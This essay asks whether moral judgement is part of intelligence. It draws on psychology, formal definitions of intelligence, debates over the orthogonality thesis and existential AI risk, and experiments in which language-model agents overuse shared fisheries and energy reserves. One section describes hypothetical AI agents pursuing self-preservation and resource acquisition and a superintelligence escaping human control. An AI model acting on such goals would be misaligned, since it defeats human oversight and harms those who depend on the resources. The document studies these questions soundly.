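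*Intelligence and Moral Development* notes that the result differs from those of most earlier studies, which found gifted young people ahead in moral reasoning. The studies may not conflict, since most of the earlier ones tested older participants with abstract dilemmas, and many relied on teachers to identify the gifted without measuring intelligence. Intelligence probably helps people handle complicated moral arguments but has much less effect on whether they would feel bad about hurting someone.

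### Brain damage and psychopathy

Gardner regarded brain damage as the most instructive evidence for a separate ability. If moral intelligence exists, an injury should sometimes remove it and leave the rest of the mind intact.

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two people who seemed to fit the idea of a separate moral intelligence. A car had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a brain tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both had damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. They grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally, and as adults they had normal scores on standard intelligence tests. But both lied, stole and attacked people, showed little remorse and neglected their own children.

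Unlike the patients Roskies discussed, who were injured as adults, Anderson's two patients could not reliably say what was right. Faced with Kohlberg's dilemmas, they reasoned mainly about avoiding punishment, as young children do. One explanation is that people need normal emotional reactions in childhood to learn moral concepts, but can keep the concepts if they lose those reactions later. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues studied a larger group with early damage and found that its members were more willing than others to approve of breaking moral rules for their own benefit.

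This is the best evidence that moral understanding can fail while general intelligence survives. It is less clear that the injuries damaged a specifically moral ability. Anderson's two patients also did badly in a card game where only their own winnings were at stake, because they kept choosing packs that paid well at first but cost more later. Both managed their own lives so poorly that they depended on others. Neither looked after their future interests, which a capable egoist would do, so both may have lacked a general ability to learn from bad consequences, whether for themselves or for others.

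Psychopathy should be closer to the egoist's case, since some people with psychopathic traits plan competently. The older finding that psychopathic offenders confuse moral wrongs with breaches of convention has not held up well. Offenders in that research wanted to appear reformed, which gave them a reason to call every offence serious. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and two colleagues removed this incentive by telling 109 prisoners how many acts on a list were moral wrongs and asking them to identify those acts. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some of the individual traits that make up psychopathy did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and two colleagues found only small links between psychopathy and moral judgement.

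General intelligence also does not seem to protect people against psychopathy. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined the available studies in 2013 and found almost no relation between the two. Most people with strong psychopathic traits can probably recognise ordinary wrongs about as well as others of similar intelligence, and differ mainly in how much they care. If so, a test of moral ability would miss many of the people a fishing village most needs to identify.

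### Do cleverer players cooperate more?

Intelligence could still protect a shared resource by making people better at pursuing their own long-term interests. In a 2008 review of repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments at American universities, Garett Jones found that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average admission-test score. Universities differ in many other ways, so this was only suggestive evidence that intelligence increases cooperation.

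Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos published a better test in 2019. They gave students a standard test of abstract reasoning and, without telling them why, put high scorers and low scorers into separate groups. Within each group, pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance that the pair would play another, and players got new partners when a game ended.

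Each player got 48 points a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player 12. A game lasted four rounds on average. Suppose a player expects her partner either to defect throughout or to cooperate until she defects and then defect for good. Her expected total is:

| | Partner cooperates until she defects | Partner always defects |
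|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates until the partner defects** | 4 × 48 = 192 | 12 + 3 × 25 = 87 |
| **She always defects** | 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 | 4 × 25 = 100 |

An egoist who cooperates risks 13 points for the chance to gain 67, so she should cooperate if she thinks there is at least a 16 per cent chance that her partner will too. As the folk theorem implies, she does not need to care about her partner.

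Both kinds of group began with similar rates of cooperation. With experience, the high scorers came to cooperate almost all the time, while cooperation among the low scorers declined. The low scorers responded less consistently when a partner cooperated, and these small lapses accumulated.

The results suggest that the high scorers cooperated more mainly because they were better at strategy, not because they were kinder. If kindness had made the difference, they should have cooperated more from the start. Intelligence also mattered most in games where a player could gain immediately from an act but lose more later, and working out the consequences is most useful in those games. When the researchers grouped players by personality, agreeableness, which covers kindness and trust, affected cooperation only temporarily.

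The most telling comparison was with a version in which the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, so that a game lasted two rounds on average. An egoist then had reason to cooperate only if she thought her partner was at least 38 per cent likely to do so. In this version the high scorers cooperated no more than the low scorers. Their partners stood to lose as much in any given round as before, so someone who cooperated out of concern for them would have had the same reason to keep cooperating.

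## Moral judgement within a single definition of intelligence (since 2007)

Gardner could leave morality off his list of separate intelligences, but people who think there is only one intelligence have to decide whether it includes moral judgement. Their answers depend on how they define intelligence.

The definitions differ most over whether someone like the following skipper is highly intelligent or whether her actions count against her intelligence. She builds her own sonar, finds every fish in the village lake, hides her catch from the inspectors and sells it all. The village lived on those fish, so it breaks up, while she retires abroad on the money.

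### Intelligence as earning reward

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would cover machines as well as people. They collected ten definitions by psychologists and noticed that these described people succeeding at something without specifying what. Their own summary is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula for the intelligence, Υ, of an agent π:

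Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

The terms mean the following:

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule for choosing the next action in the light of every observation, reward and action so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a lake. It determines how likely each observation and reward is after each action.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
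- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the weight of that environment in the total. Each additional bit halves it, so simple environments count for more.

Because of the weights, agents score higher if they prefer simple explanations. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it does well in only one of infinitely many environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest possible score because it always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, given everything it has observed. No computer could run AIXI or calculate *K* exactly, so the formula defines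 intelligence but is not a practical test.

Critics complained that Legg and Hutter had left out consciousness, emotion and love. Legg and Hutter replied that these mattered for their purpose only if they measurably affected performance. The same reasoning applies to moral judgement. Suppose there are only two environments, both lakes. In the first, the reward is the skipper's own income, and she gets 0.9 by emptying the lake and 0.5 by holding back. In the second, the reward is how well the whole village does, and she gets 0.1 by emptying the lake and 0.9 by holding back. If the second lake needs a program two bits longer because it has to track more people, it counts a quarter as much as the first.

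| Agent | Score if the second lake counts a quarter as much | Score if both lakes count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Learns which act brings reward, and does it | 0.9 + 0.225 = 1.125 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 |
| Always empties the lake | 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 |
| Always holds back | 0.5 + 0.225 = 0.725 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |

The agent in the top row needs some moral skill, because she can do well in the second lake only by working out what is good for the villagers. But she uses that skill only where it earns reward. A firm moral motive lowers an agent's score, because an agent who always holds back loses 0.4 in the first lake. By this definition the skipper may well be brilliant, provided she could have managed the lake for the village just as skilfully if that had been her goal.

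The order of the bottom two rows depends on the weights, which depend on the computer language (the "reference machine") used to measure the programs. A language with a short word for "the whole village" could make the second program as short as the first, and the agent who always holds back would then score higher than the one who never does. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can change how agents compare, though they expect the effect to be small for very capable agents. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) makes the stronger objection that some choice of machine can make any software agent optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects basing the definition on simplicity. These are serious problems for anyone who wants an objective scale, but they make less difference to the place of morality,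 because an agent gets credit only for reward under any set of weights.

Foresight counts in the same way. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb without reward and get a larger one on the way down. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs. Similarly, a skipper who overfishes because she can't see that waiting would pay her better is less intelligent. Clark's whale owner saw everything correctly and preferred the money, so she does not count as less intelligent.

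A disaster also doesn't prove that anyone was stupid. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and hands over each one if you say "yes" to it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person would say "yes", but this time the man shoots whoever says it. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said "no" and lived. Intelligence depends on whether the choice was likely to succeed given the evidence available. A village that ruined its lake because of a careful but mistaken fish count could have been as intelligent as one whose lake survived.

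### Bostrom and the orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "intelligence" in nearly the same sense, roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This definition makes his orthogonality thesis fairly natural. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent can search intelligently for the best way to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible. The words "more or less" allow for awkward cases, such as an agent whose goal is to become stupid.

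The thesis concerns what is possible. Bostrom did not claim that every combination is equally likely, or that intelligent agents usually have strange goals.

Bostrom considered an example of Parfit's that seems to count against his view. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, though he knows that the agony will be just as bad when it comes. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Bostrom replied that he could grant this, because the man might lack some other part of full rationality but still be excellent at planning and prediction, and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

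The same reply applies to moral goals. David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, no amount of knowledge alone would move the skipper to spare the lake. But Bostrom argued that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent may have other desires strong enough to outweigh them, or may lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths fully.

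A paperclip maximiser treats people as an egoist does, as means or obstacles, though it isn't strictly an egoist because it need not have any welfare to care about. Bostrom also argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Such an agent may therefore protect a shared resource while it needs the resource, then use it up.

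### Sternberg's adaptive intelligence

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg has spent much of his career arguing that intelligence tests measure too little. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) begins with a paradox. Most experts define intelligence in terms of the ability to adapt to one's environment, and IQ scores rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century. Yet carbon dioxide emissions reached a record in 2018, air pollution is linked to about 4.2 million deaths a year, and people have overused antibiotics until some no longer work. Sternberg cites research showing that general intelligence is a poor predictor of people's views on climate change, so he doesn't think these problems come only from people with low scores.

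He considers several ways out of the paradox:

- General intelligence may have nothing to do with adaptation. Sternberg asks what it is for in that case, and remarks that if a species is intelligent enough to extinguish itself, nobody will be left to say whether the argument was right.
- It may help individuals to adapt, but not species. He answers that the usual measures of individual success, such as school grades and income, reflect what one culture happens to value. A manager who grows rich by polluting the ocean does well on them.
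- Intelligent life may always destroy itself, which would explain why no aliens have visited us. He answers that a fatal set of skills should go by some other name.
- Greed, psychopathy or foolishness may do the damage, and not any lack of intelligence.

Sternberg once accepted a version of the last of these. He added wisdom to his own theory of intelligence, so that people who used their other abilities for harmful ends would get a lower overall rating. He now thinks this only partly worked. Someone might be creative enough to invent a weapon that could end civilisation, analytical enough to make it work, and practical enough to deliver it. If the four abilities counted equally, and she scored 0 out of 10 for wisdom but 10 for each of the others, her average would still be 7.5.

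His solution is to define *adaptive intelligence* as intelligence that serves biological adaptation, which includes the survival of the species. Adapting can mean changing oneself, changing the environment or finding a new one. Cockroaches have lasted about 300 million years, but they are not very intelligent by this definition because they do much less to change their environment or find a new one.

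Sternberg anticipates the objection that greed is a failure of motive, not intelligence. He grants that this may be largely correct for general intelligence. But adaptive intelligence by definition requires behaviour that helps the species or one's genes survive, so anyone who helps make the planet uninhabitable has shown too little of it, whatever the reason.

This reply gives the skipper a new label but doesn't explain why she acted as she did. She may have misjudged how fast fish breed, or she may have judged it correctly and not cared. She counts as adaptively unintelligent in both cases, but a village that wanted to stop the next skipper from doing the same would need to explain the biology in the first case and hire inspectors in the second. Sternberg argues more convincingly that choosing number puzzles as the measure of intelligence is also a value judgement, but it doesn't follow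 that wanting one's species to survive is an ability.

Sternberg's appeal to biology is also weaker than it looks. He writes that evolutionary biologists scarcely pay attention to individuals, because they want to understand adaptation in species and larger groups. But since George Williams's *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), many biologists have explained most adaptations by the advantage they give to individuals or their genes, and have been wary of appeals to the good of the species. Sternberg says it makes no difference to his argument whether the species or a person's own genes are at risk, but in a commons it can matter a great deal, because a herdsman who overgrazes a pasture and raises more children on the proceeds may spread his genes while the pasture fails. The skipper has even adapted in one of Sternberg's three ways, by finding a new environment, and her children may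 thrive there.

In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), Sternberg applies the theory to the tragedy of the commons. In his example, a clever farmer takes more than his share, and others copy him until the grass runs out. "How intelligent were the farmers, really?" Sternberg asks. He blames the outcome on a habit of looking at short-term consequences for individuals instead of long-term ones, which he calls a flaw in people's intelligence.

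Short-sightedness ruins some pastures, but far-sighted egoists can ruin them too. It is also unclear how to rate a farmer who holds back while the rest don't, like the majority in Hauser and colleagues' game whose pools collapsed anyway. Judged by survival, those players failed because of what other people did. Judging them by their good intentions instead would change the definition from one based on adaptation to one based on motive.

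Sternberg mentions a reviewer who did not accept that humanity is committing mass suicide. He replies that a suicide can be slow and collective, and that poisoning the water and air gradually has the same effect as doing it at once. His reply defends the word "suicide", but the reviewer may also have doubted the prediction. Sternberg also says his research shows that practical and academic intelligence are only weakly related. In 2003 the psychologist Linda Gottfredson published a long critique of that work, arguing that the evidence for a separate practical intelligence was thin. If she is right, Sternberg has less reason to expect an ability to deal with real-world problems to be distinct from general intelligence.

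Sternberg allows for honest error. He says people who burned coal when the best evidence favoured it may have been adaptively intelligent, so his judgement of a society depends partly on what its members could have known. This puts his view closer to Legg and Hutter's than his emphasis on survival suggests.

### Would a very intelligent agent reconsider its goals?

Bostrom's thesis became a premise in a widely discussed argument about artificial intelligence. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set it out as follows:

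1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true if read charitably, but that these readings use "intelligence" in two different senses. The first premise requires *general* intelligence, the kind humans have and a superintelligence would have more of. The second requires *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal without examining it. If the word means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

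Müller and Cannon use a dilemma to argue that one meaning cannot serve for both. A program that plays superhuman chess is not dangerous, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and realise that it needs electricity, that its opponents have minds it could influence, and that it can't win if someone turns it off. But an agent that can do this, they argue, should also be able to ask whether winning matters. They imagine a vastly improved Go program that works out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, yet never thinks that some things are more important than Go. They call the line between these two thoughts arbitrary.

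People can reflect on their goals as well as pursue them. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. A general may give up a battle to win the war, while a foot soldier only looks for good ways to carry out his orders. Müller and Cannon conclude that an intelligence general enough to escape our control would probably also be able to reflect on its goals, and that nobody has shown it would keep bad ones. They accept that a powerful but merely instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

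The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, but doubts that it would often change that goal. Suppose someone asks a paperclip maximiser whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it will usually make more paperclips by remaining a paperclip maximiser.

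A paperclip maximiser would change its goal if it expected this to lead to more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the maximiser and can read its code. The other AI offers to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser works out that accepting leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites itself. Parfit's egoist could similarly change her character if she expected her life to go better as a result.

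Häggström also thinks that Müller and Cannon use "accessible" in two senses when they say that some thoughts are not accessible to the program. The program can *consider* the statement that killing everyone would be bad, but whether it will *accept* the statement depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the statement may be false, and a more intelligent program will be better at rejecting it, as it will be with other false statements. If it means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the program can accept that the statement is true and carry on regardless.

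Häggström's reply shows that the distinction between the two thoughts isn't arbitrary. A Go player who wants to win has a reason to think about electricity, because a power cut would stop her from winning, but wanting to win gives her no similar reason to ask whether winning is worthwhile.

Müller and Cannon can still point out that people revise their goals. Häggström suggests that people do this out of confusion, trying out several final goals because they lack a clear view of their own. A simpler explanation is that most people care about more than one thing. A skipper who stops overfishing after some thought may have cared about her neighbours all along. Her change of mind leaves open both what an agent with a single concern would do and whether advanced AI systems would have a single, fixed concern. Häggström admits that he assumes stable final goals are possible, and that this makes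 part of his argument somewhat circular.

### Moral truths and the motive to act on them

Häggström thinks his argument would fail if three things were all true: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

All three conditions have to hold. Someone might give the first a 60 per cent chance, the second 70 per cent if the first held, and the third 50 per cent if both held. She would then put the chance of all three at 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 21 per cent. If she had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent without considering these conditions, and thought the Tall Order would remove the risk entirely, she should lower her estimate to 7.9 per cent.

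Moral judgement might not remove the risk of collective catastrophe entirely, because an agent's morality could itself lead to one. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of a case in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace us with something better at it. Bostrom suggested letting the superintelligence have almost all of the accessible universe while we keep the Milky Way.

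Careful reasoning might make the outlook of an agent that cares only about paperclips more coherent without bringing it any closer to ours. A moral realist may reply that a superintelligence would discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones. But mistakes in arithmetic tend to lead to contradictions or practical failures, such as a collapsed bridge, and it is much less clear that the agent would ever encounter comparable evidence of a moral mistake.

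The third condition is also stronger than what most internalists believe, because they allow that other desires can outweigh a moral motive. An internalist can say that the skipper feels a faint reluctance that the money overcomes, or that she feels nothing and so isn't really making a moral judgement, but the lake ends up empty either way.

The philosopher Leonard Dung defended the possibility of an immoral superintelligence in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024). He said the argument from realism and internalism rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies. A second argument holds that intelligence and the capacity for moral reasoning depend on each other, so an agent can't have much of one without the other. Dung replied that even if this is true, the orthogonality thesis is about an agent's goals and not its abilities, so a superintelligence might reason superbly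 about morality and still have other goals.

Peter Railton had given reasons to think the two abilities are closely connected. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggested that people may not need a special moral faculty. Children learn much about causes, language and other people's aims through general processes of learning from experience, and the same processes could make them sensitive to harm, help and trustworthiness. If so, artificial systems might learn such things too. His suggestion would fit the two patients Anderson studied, whose early brain injuries left them unable to learn either from harm to others or from their own losses.

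Railton's and Dung's views are compatible. An agent may learn what hurts people the same way it learns where fish gather, and how it uses either piece of knowledge depends on what it wants.

### What people infer from a clever machine

Many people seem to assume that ability and good motives go together. In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested this in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in total. For one pilot study, they recruited 400 people in the United Kingdom and kept the 331 who passed attention checks.

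The studies found that people who think an AI system is more intelligent also tend to infer that it is more moral, which affects how much they trust it and how dangerous they think it is. Participants inferred both that the system was better at moral matters and that it was more motivated to act morally. If Railton is right, the first inference may often be reasonable. Bostrom's thesis gives reason to doubt the second, which could lead someone to put the most intelligent applicant in charge of the lake. The studies measured people's impressions, not how any AI system behaves, so they can't show how often either inference is wrong.

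### Three ways to classify moral judgement

Moral judgement could be a separate ability, a part of general ability, or something that depends on motive and isn't an ability. Each possibility leads to different expectations about the skipper and people like her.

| Classification | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ability | People of equal general intelligence differ reliably in how well they judge moral matters, and training can improve this without improving their other reasoning | Moral tests predict nothing once researchers allow for general intelligence |
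| Part of general ability | Better reasoners judge moral matters better, including when they don't intend to act on the judgement | Excellent reasoners who know the facts often misjudge simple moral cases |
| Motive, not ability | Clever egoists judge much as others do, but behave differently when the gain is large and nobody is watching | People who care equally about others behave differently because some judge better |

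The second and third classifications can both be right if they are about different things. The skipper's judgement that emptying the lake would be wrong may come from her general ability, and her decision to empty it from her motives. The evidence that verbal ability explains much of people's scores on the Defining Issues Test fits the second classification better than the first, although the test measures only one kind of moral reasoning.

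Sternberg's definition doesn't fit easily into the table. He counts both ignorance and greed as low adaptive intelligence, so he would have to separate them to predict whether teaching people more would change what they do.

One way to tell ability from motive is to give an agent more time to think and change nothing else. If people overfish because they reason badly, more thought should make them hold back more often, but if they do it because they care only about themselves, more thought may only help them find the fish and avoid inspectors. Researchers can now test this with language models by letting one version reason at length before choosing and having another answer at once.

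## Language-model agents sharing a resource (since 2024)

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Since 2024, researchers have put them in charge of simulated lakes, pastures and power supplies to see whether the models use up these resources. Each agent in these experiments is a copy of a model given written instructions (a prompt) that describe its situation and sometimes its goal.

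Human fishers' intelligence, loyalties and village rules occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them prevented overfishing. With language models, researchers can change one and hold the others fixed. They can vary how long a model reasons, which helps separate ability from motive. They can also instruct it to be selfish or public-spirited, and let it fish with or without a vote on the rules. If a selfish instruction is enough to make a model empty the lake, that is evidence about whether a capable egoist can be trusted.

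Language models are not pure egoists, though, even when prompted to be. Developers train them on human writing, including moral arguments and discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, and then train them further to be helpful. A model with a selfish prompt may be imitating how people write about selfish characters, and it loses nothing when a simulated lake runs dry. Most of the experiments also use small models to save money, so stronger models may behave differently.

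### The GovSim fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, introduced a simulation called GovSim. The GovSim fishery works like the earlier lake with five fishers, but the fish double every month instead of every year, so each agent can safely take 10 tons a month. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and talk about it. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, but the agents graze sheep on a pasture or run factories that pollute a river.

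The main comparison covers 13 models, each run five times in each version. A run counts as a success if the resource lasts 12 months.

| Model | Successful runs out of 15 | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 3.9 |
| The other eight | 0 | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Clever selfishness does not explain these results well. The weakest models emptied the resource in the first month and got 20 tons each, when taking 10 tons a month would have brought them 120 each over the year. An egoist who expected the others to take as much as they could would have done the same, but these agents could talk and had good reason to try an agreement first. Piatti and colleagues think most of the models could not work out the long-term effects of what they took. Models that were better at forming beliefs about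 other agents kept the resource going longer, with a correlation of 0.83. But stronger models tend to be better at most things, so the correlation does not show that this particular skill made the difference. Conversation also reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

The researchers then added an agent that was close to an egoist. Four copies of GPT-4o fished together for three months before a fifth joined them, instructed to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The success rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one successful run, the newcomer took a huge catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. Its instructions had not changed, so its restraint probably depended on what the others said and might do.

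In another version, the agents read an extra sentence when they chose their catch. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), the sentence says that if everyone takes more than a stated amount, the resource will shrink next month. Piatti and colleagues call this universalisation and report that it made the resource last significantly longer.

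Alger and Weibull treat universalisation as a motive, but the extra sentence gives agents a fact they would otherwise have to work out. A patient egoist could use that fact as well as anyone. So the improvement fits the explanation that the agents had been failing to look ahead, but it doesn't show that they became more moral. A useful comparison would be a prompt that stated the sustainable catch without referring to everyone.

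### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

From late 2024, developers released "reasoning" models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, preprint, June 2025) compared them with conventional models in a public goods game.

Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds without talking. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups. Each group had a shared project, which multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members. In one group, agents had another 20 tokens they could use to reward or punish each other. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took away 3. The prompt did not give the agents a goal.

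If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the agent who gave it. An agent therefore loses about 0.77 by giving a token, while the group's total rises by 0.6. Each agent ends the round with 52 tokens if everyone gives everything, and with 40 if nobody gives anything.

| Model | Type | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributions of 5 or less |
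|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Conventional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Conventional | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Conventional | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Conventional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

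The figures are averages of five runs, except those for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini, which had one run each. People in the 2006 experiment that inspired the game gave 18.3 tokens on average. They also punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

Every conventional model gave more than every reasoning model, but reasoning may not be the cause, since the two types also differ in other parts of their training. The three rows for o3-mini make a cleaner comparison because only the reasoning effort changes, and the average contribution rose with effort. Even so, at high effort the agents earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had given or punished anything. Punishments probably account for this, since each one destroys 4 tokens.

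The agents' explanations suggest another reason for the gap. One Llama agent wrote that giving all 20 tokens would maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. That is wrong unless other agents reward it generously, because it gets back only 23 per cent of what it gives. An o1-mini agent in the group without rewards or punishments wrote, correctly, that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Written explanations do not always show how a model reached its choice. If these do, some of the conventional models cooperated because they misjudged their own payoff, and better reasoning corrected that error without supplying any other motive to give.

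Later results are mixed. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), a preprint, covers three much stronger reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. Their willingness to cooperate depended more on their partner's strategy than non-reasoning models' did. The researchers also tested a "harmony game", in which cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does. The reasoning models cooperated every time, in one run per model and condition, and the non-reasoning models did not. The reasoning models seem to have understood the payoffs better, which led them to cooperate when it benefited them. The students with high reasoning scores in Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos's experiment behaved similarly.

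A second preprint gives its main result in its title, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). According to the full title, cooperation differs between providers and generations of models. If so, comparing a few models from one company can't show what effect reasoning has in general.

### Draining an energy reserve

In July 2026 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues released a preprint on agents that had their own goals and couldn't talk to each other. Four copies of a model each ran a household that produced electricity by day and used it at night. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run. They mentioned that heavy use of the shared reserve could leave the whole group with less later, but they didn't ask the agents to protect the reserve.

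Each household needs 10 kilowatt-hours a night and can cover 7.25 from its own daytime surplus, so the four together want 11 from the reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 and refills fastest when it is half full. With refill rate *r*, the most it can regain in a day is

*r* × 60/4.

At the lowest rate tested, 0.611, this comes to 9.17 kilowatt-hours. The households want 1.83 more than the reserve can replace, or a little under half a kilowatt-hour each. They can close the gap by switching off some of their less important equipment or contributing more of their daytime surplus.

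The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 ten times each in six conditions, for a total of 180 runs of 24 rounds. All three models kept the reserve at or very near half full when it could replace what the households wanted, and drained it when it couldn't. At the lowest refill rate and with little reasoning, the reserve was practically empty by the end of a night in 29 of 30 runs. The agents mostly harmed themselves, because more than 93 per cent of the electricity they had to buy from the grid came in the second half of the run.

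The researchers' calculations for self-interested users, mentioned earlier, help to explain this. At a discount factor of 0.95, those users kept the reserve going under exactly the conditions in which the models drained it, and at 0.90 they drained it about as badly as the models did. Selfishness alone was not enough to empty the reserve, since the users were equally selfish in both cases and differed only in the weight they gave to later rounds. The models behaved like egoists who gave those rounds too little weight.

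"Short-sighted" describes how the agents used the reserve, but doesn't necessarily explain why. As the researchers acknowledge, the agents may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refills, or failed to coordinate. They may also have expected a short run. A player who discounts only for the chance that the game will end expects about 20 rounds at a factor of 0.95 and about 10 at 0.90. Nobody told the agents there would be 24 rounds, so an egoist who guessed 10 might reasonably have acted as they did. The calculation also finds one approximate equilibrium among simple, constant strategies, but doesn't rule out others in which everyone drains the reserve because they expect the rest to.

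The researchers repeated the hardest condition with more reasoning. Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level fell from 46 to 10 per cent. GPT's rose from 39 to 46 per cent and Grok's stayed at 58, but neither change was statistically significant. This suggests that Gemini's agents had been failing partly because they reasoned too little, while the GPT and Grok agents either had a different problem or did not use the extra time well.

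All four agents in each run were copies of one model, as in GovSim and the public goods game, which may have made them more cooperative. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), a preprint that tests all 276 pairings of 23 models in four games, reports that similar models cooperate more with each other. Agents from different companies might therefore drain a reserve sooner. Copies also resemble Rose and her replica, a case in which some philosophers think even an egoist should cooperate. The reserve in the energy experiment still ran out, whether or not the agents reasoned this way.

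### Selfish and collective instructions in large groups

In the energy experiment, every agent had the same goal. Willis, Zhao and colleagues varied the goal and the group size in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, which appeared at a workshop in May 2026. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for a 20-round game and then write it as a program. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy, using words such as "opportunistic", and half for a collective one, using words such as "altruistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games. The programs cost almost nothing to run, so the researchers could put up to 256 of them in one group.

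The games were a public goods game, a game like Milinski's in which enough players must contribute to avert a disaster, and a game with a shared resource that regrows. The instructions made a large difference. In the public goods game, Claude's selfish strategies cooperated in 8 per cent of the situations they might face, and its collective strategies in 68 per cent.

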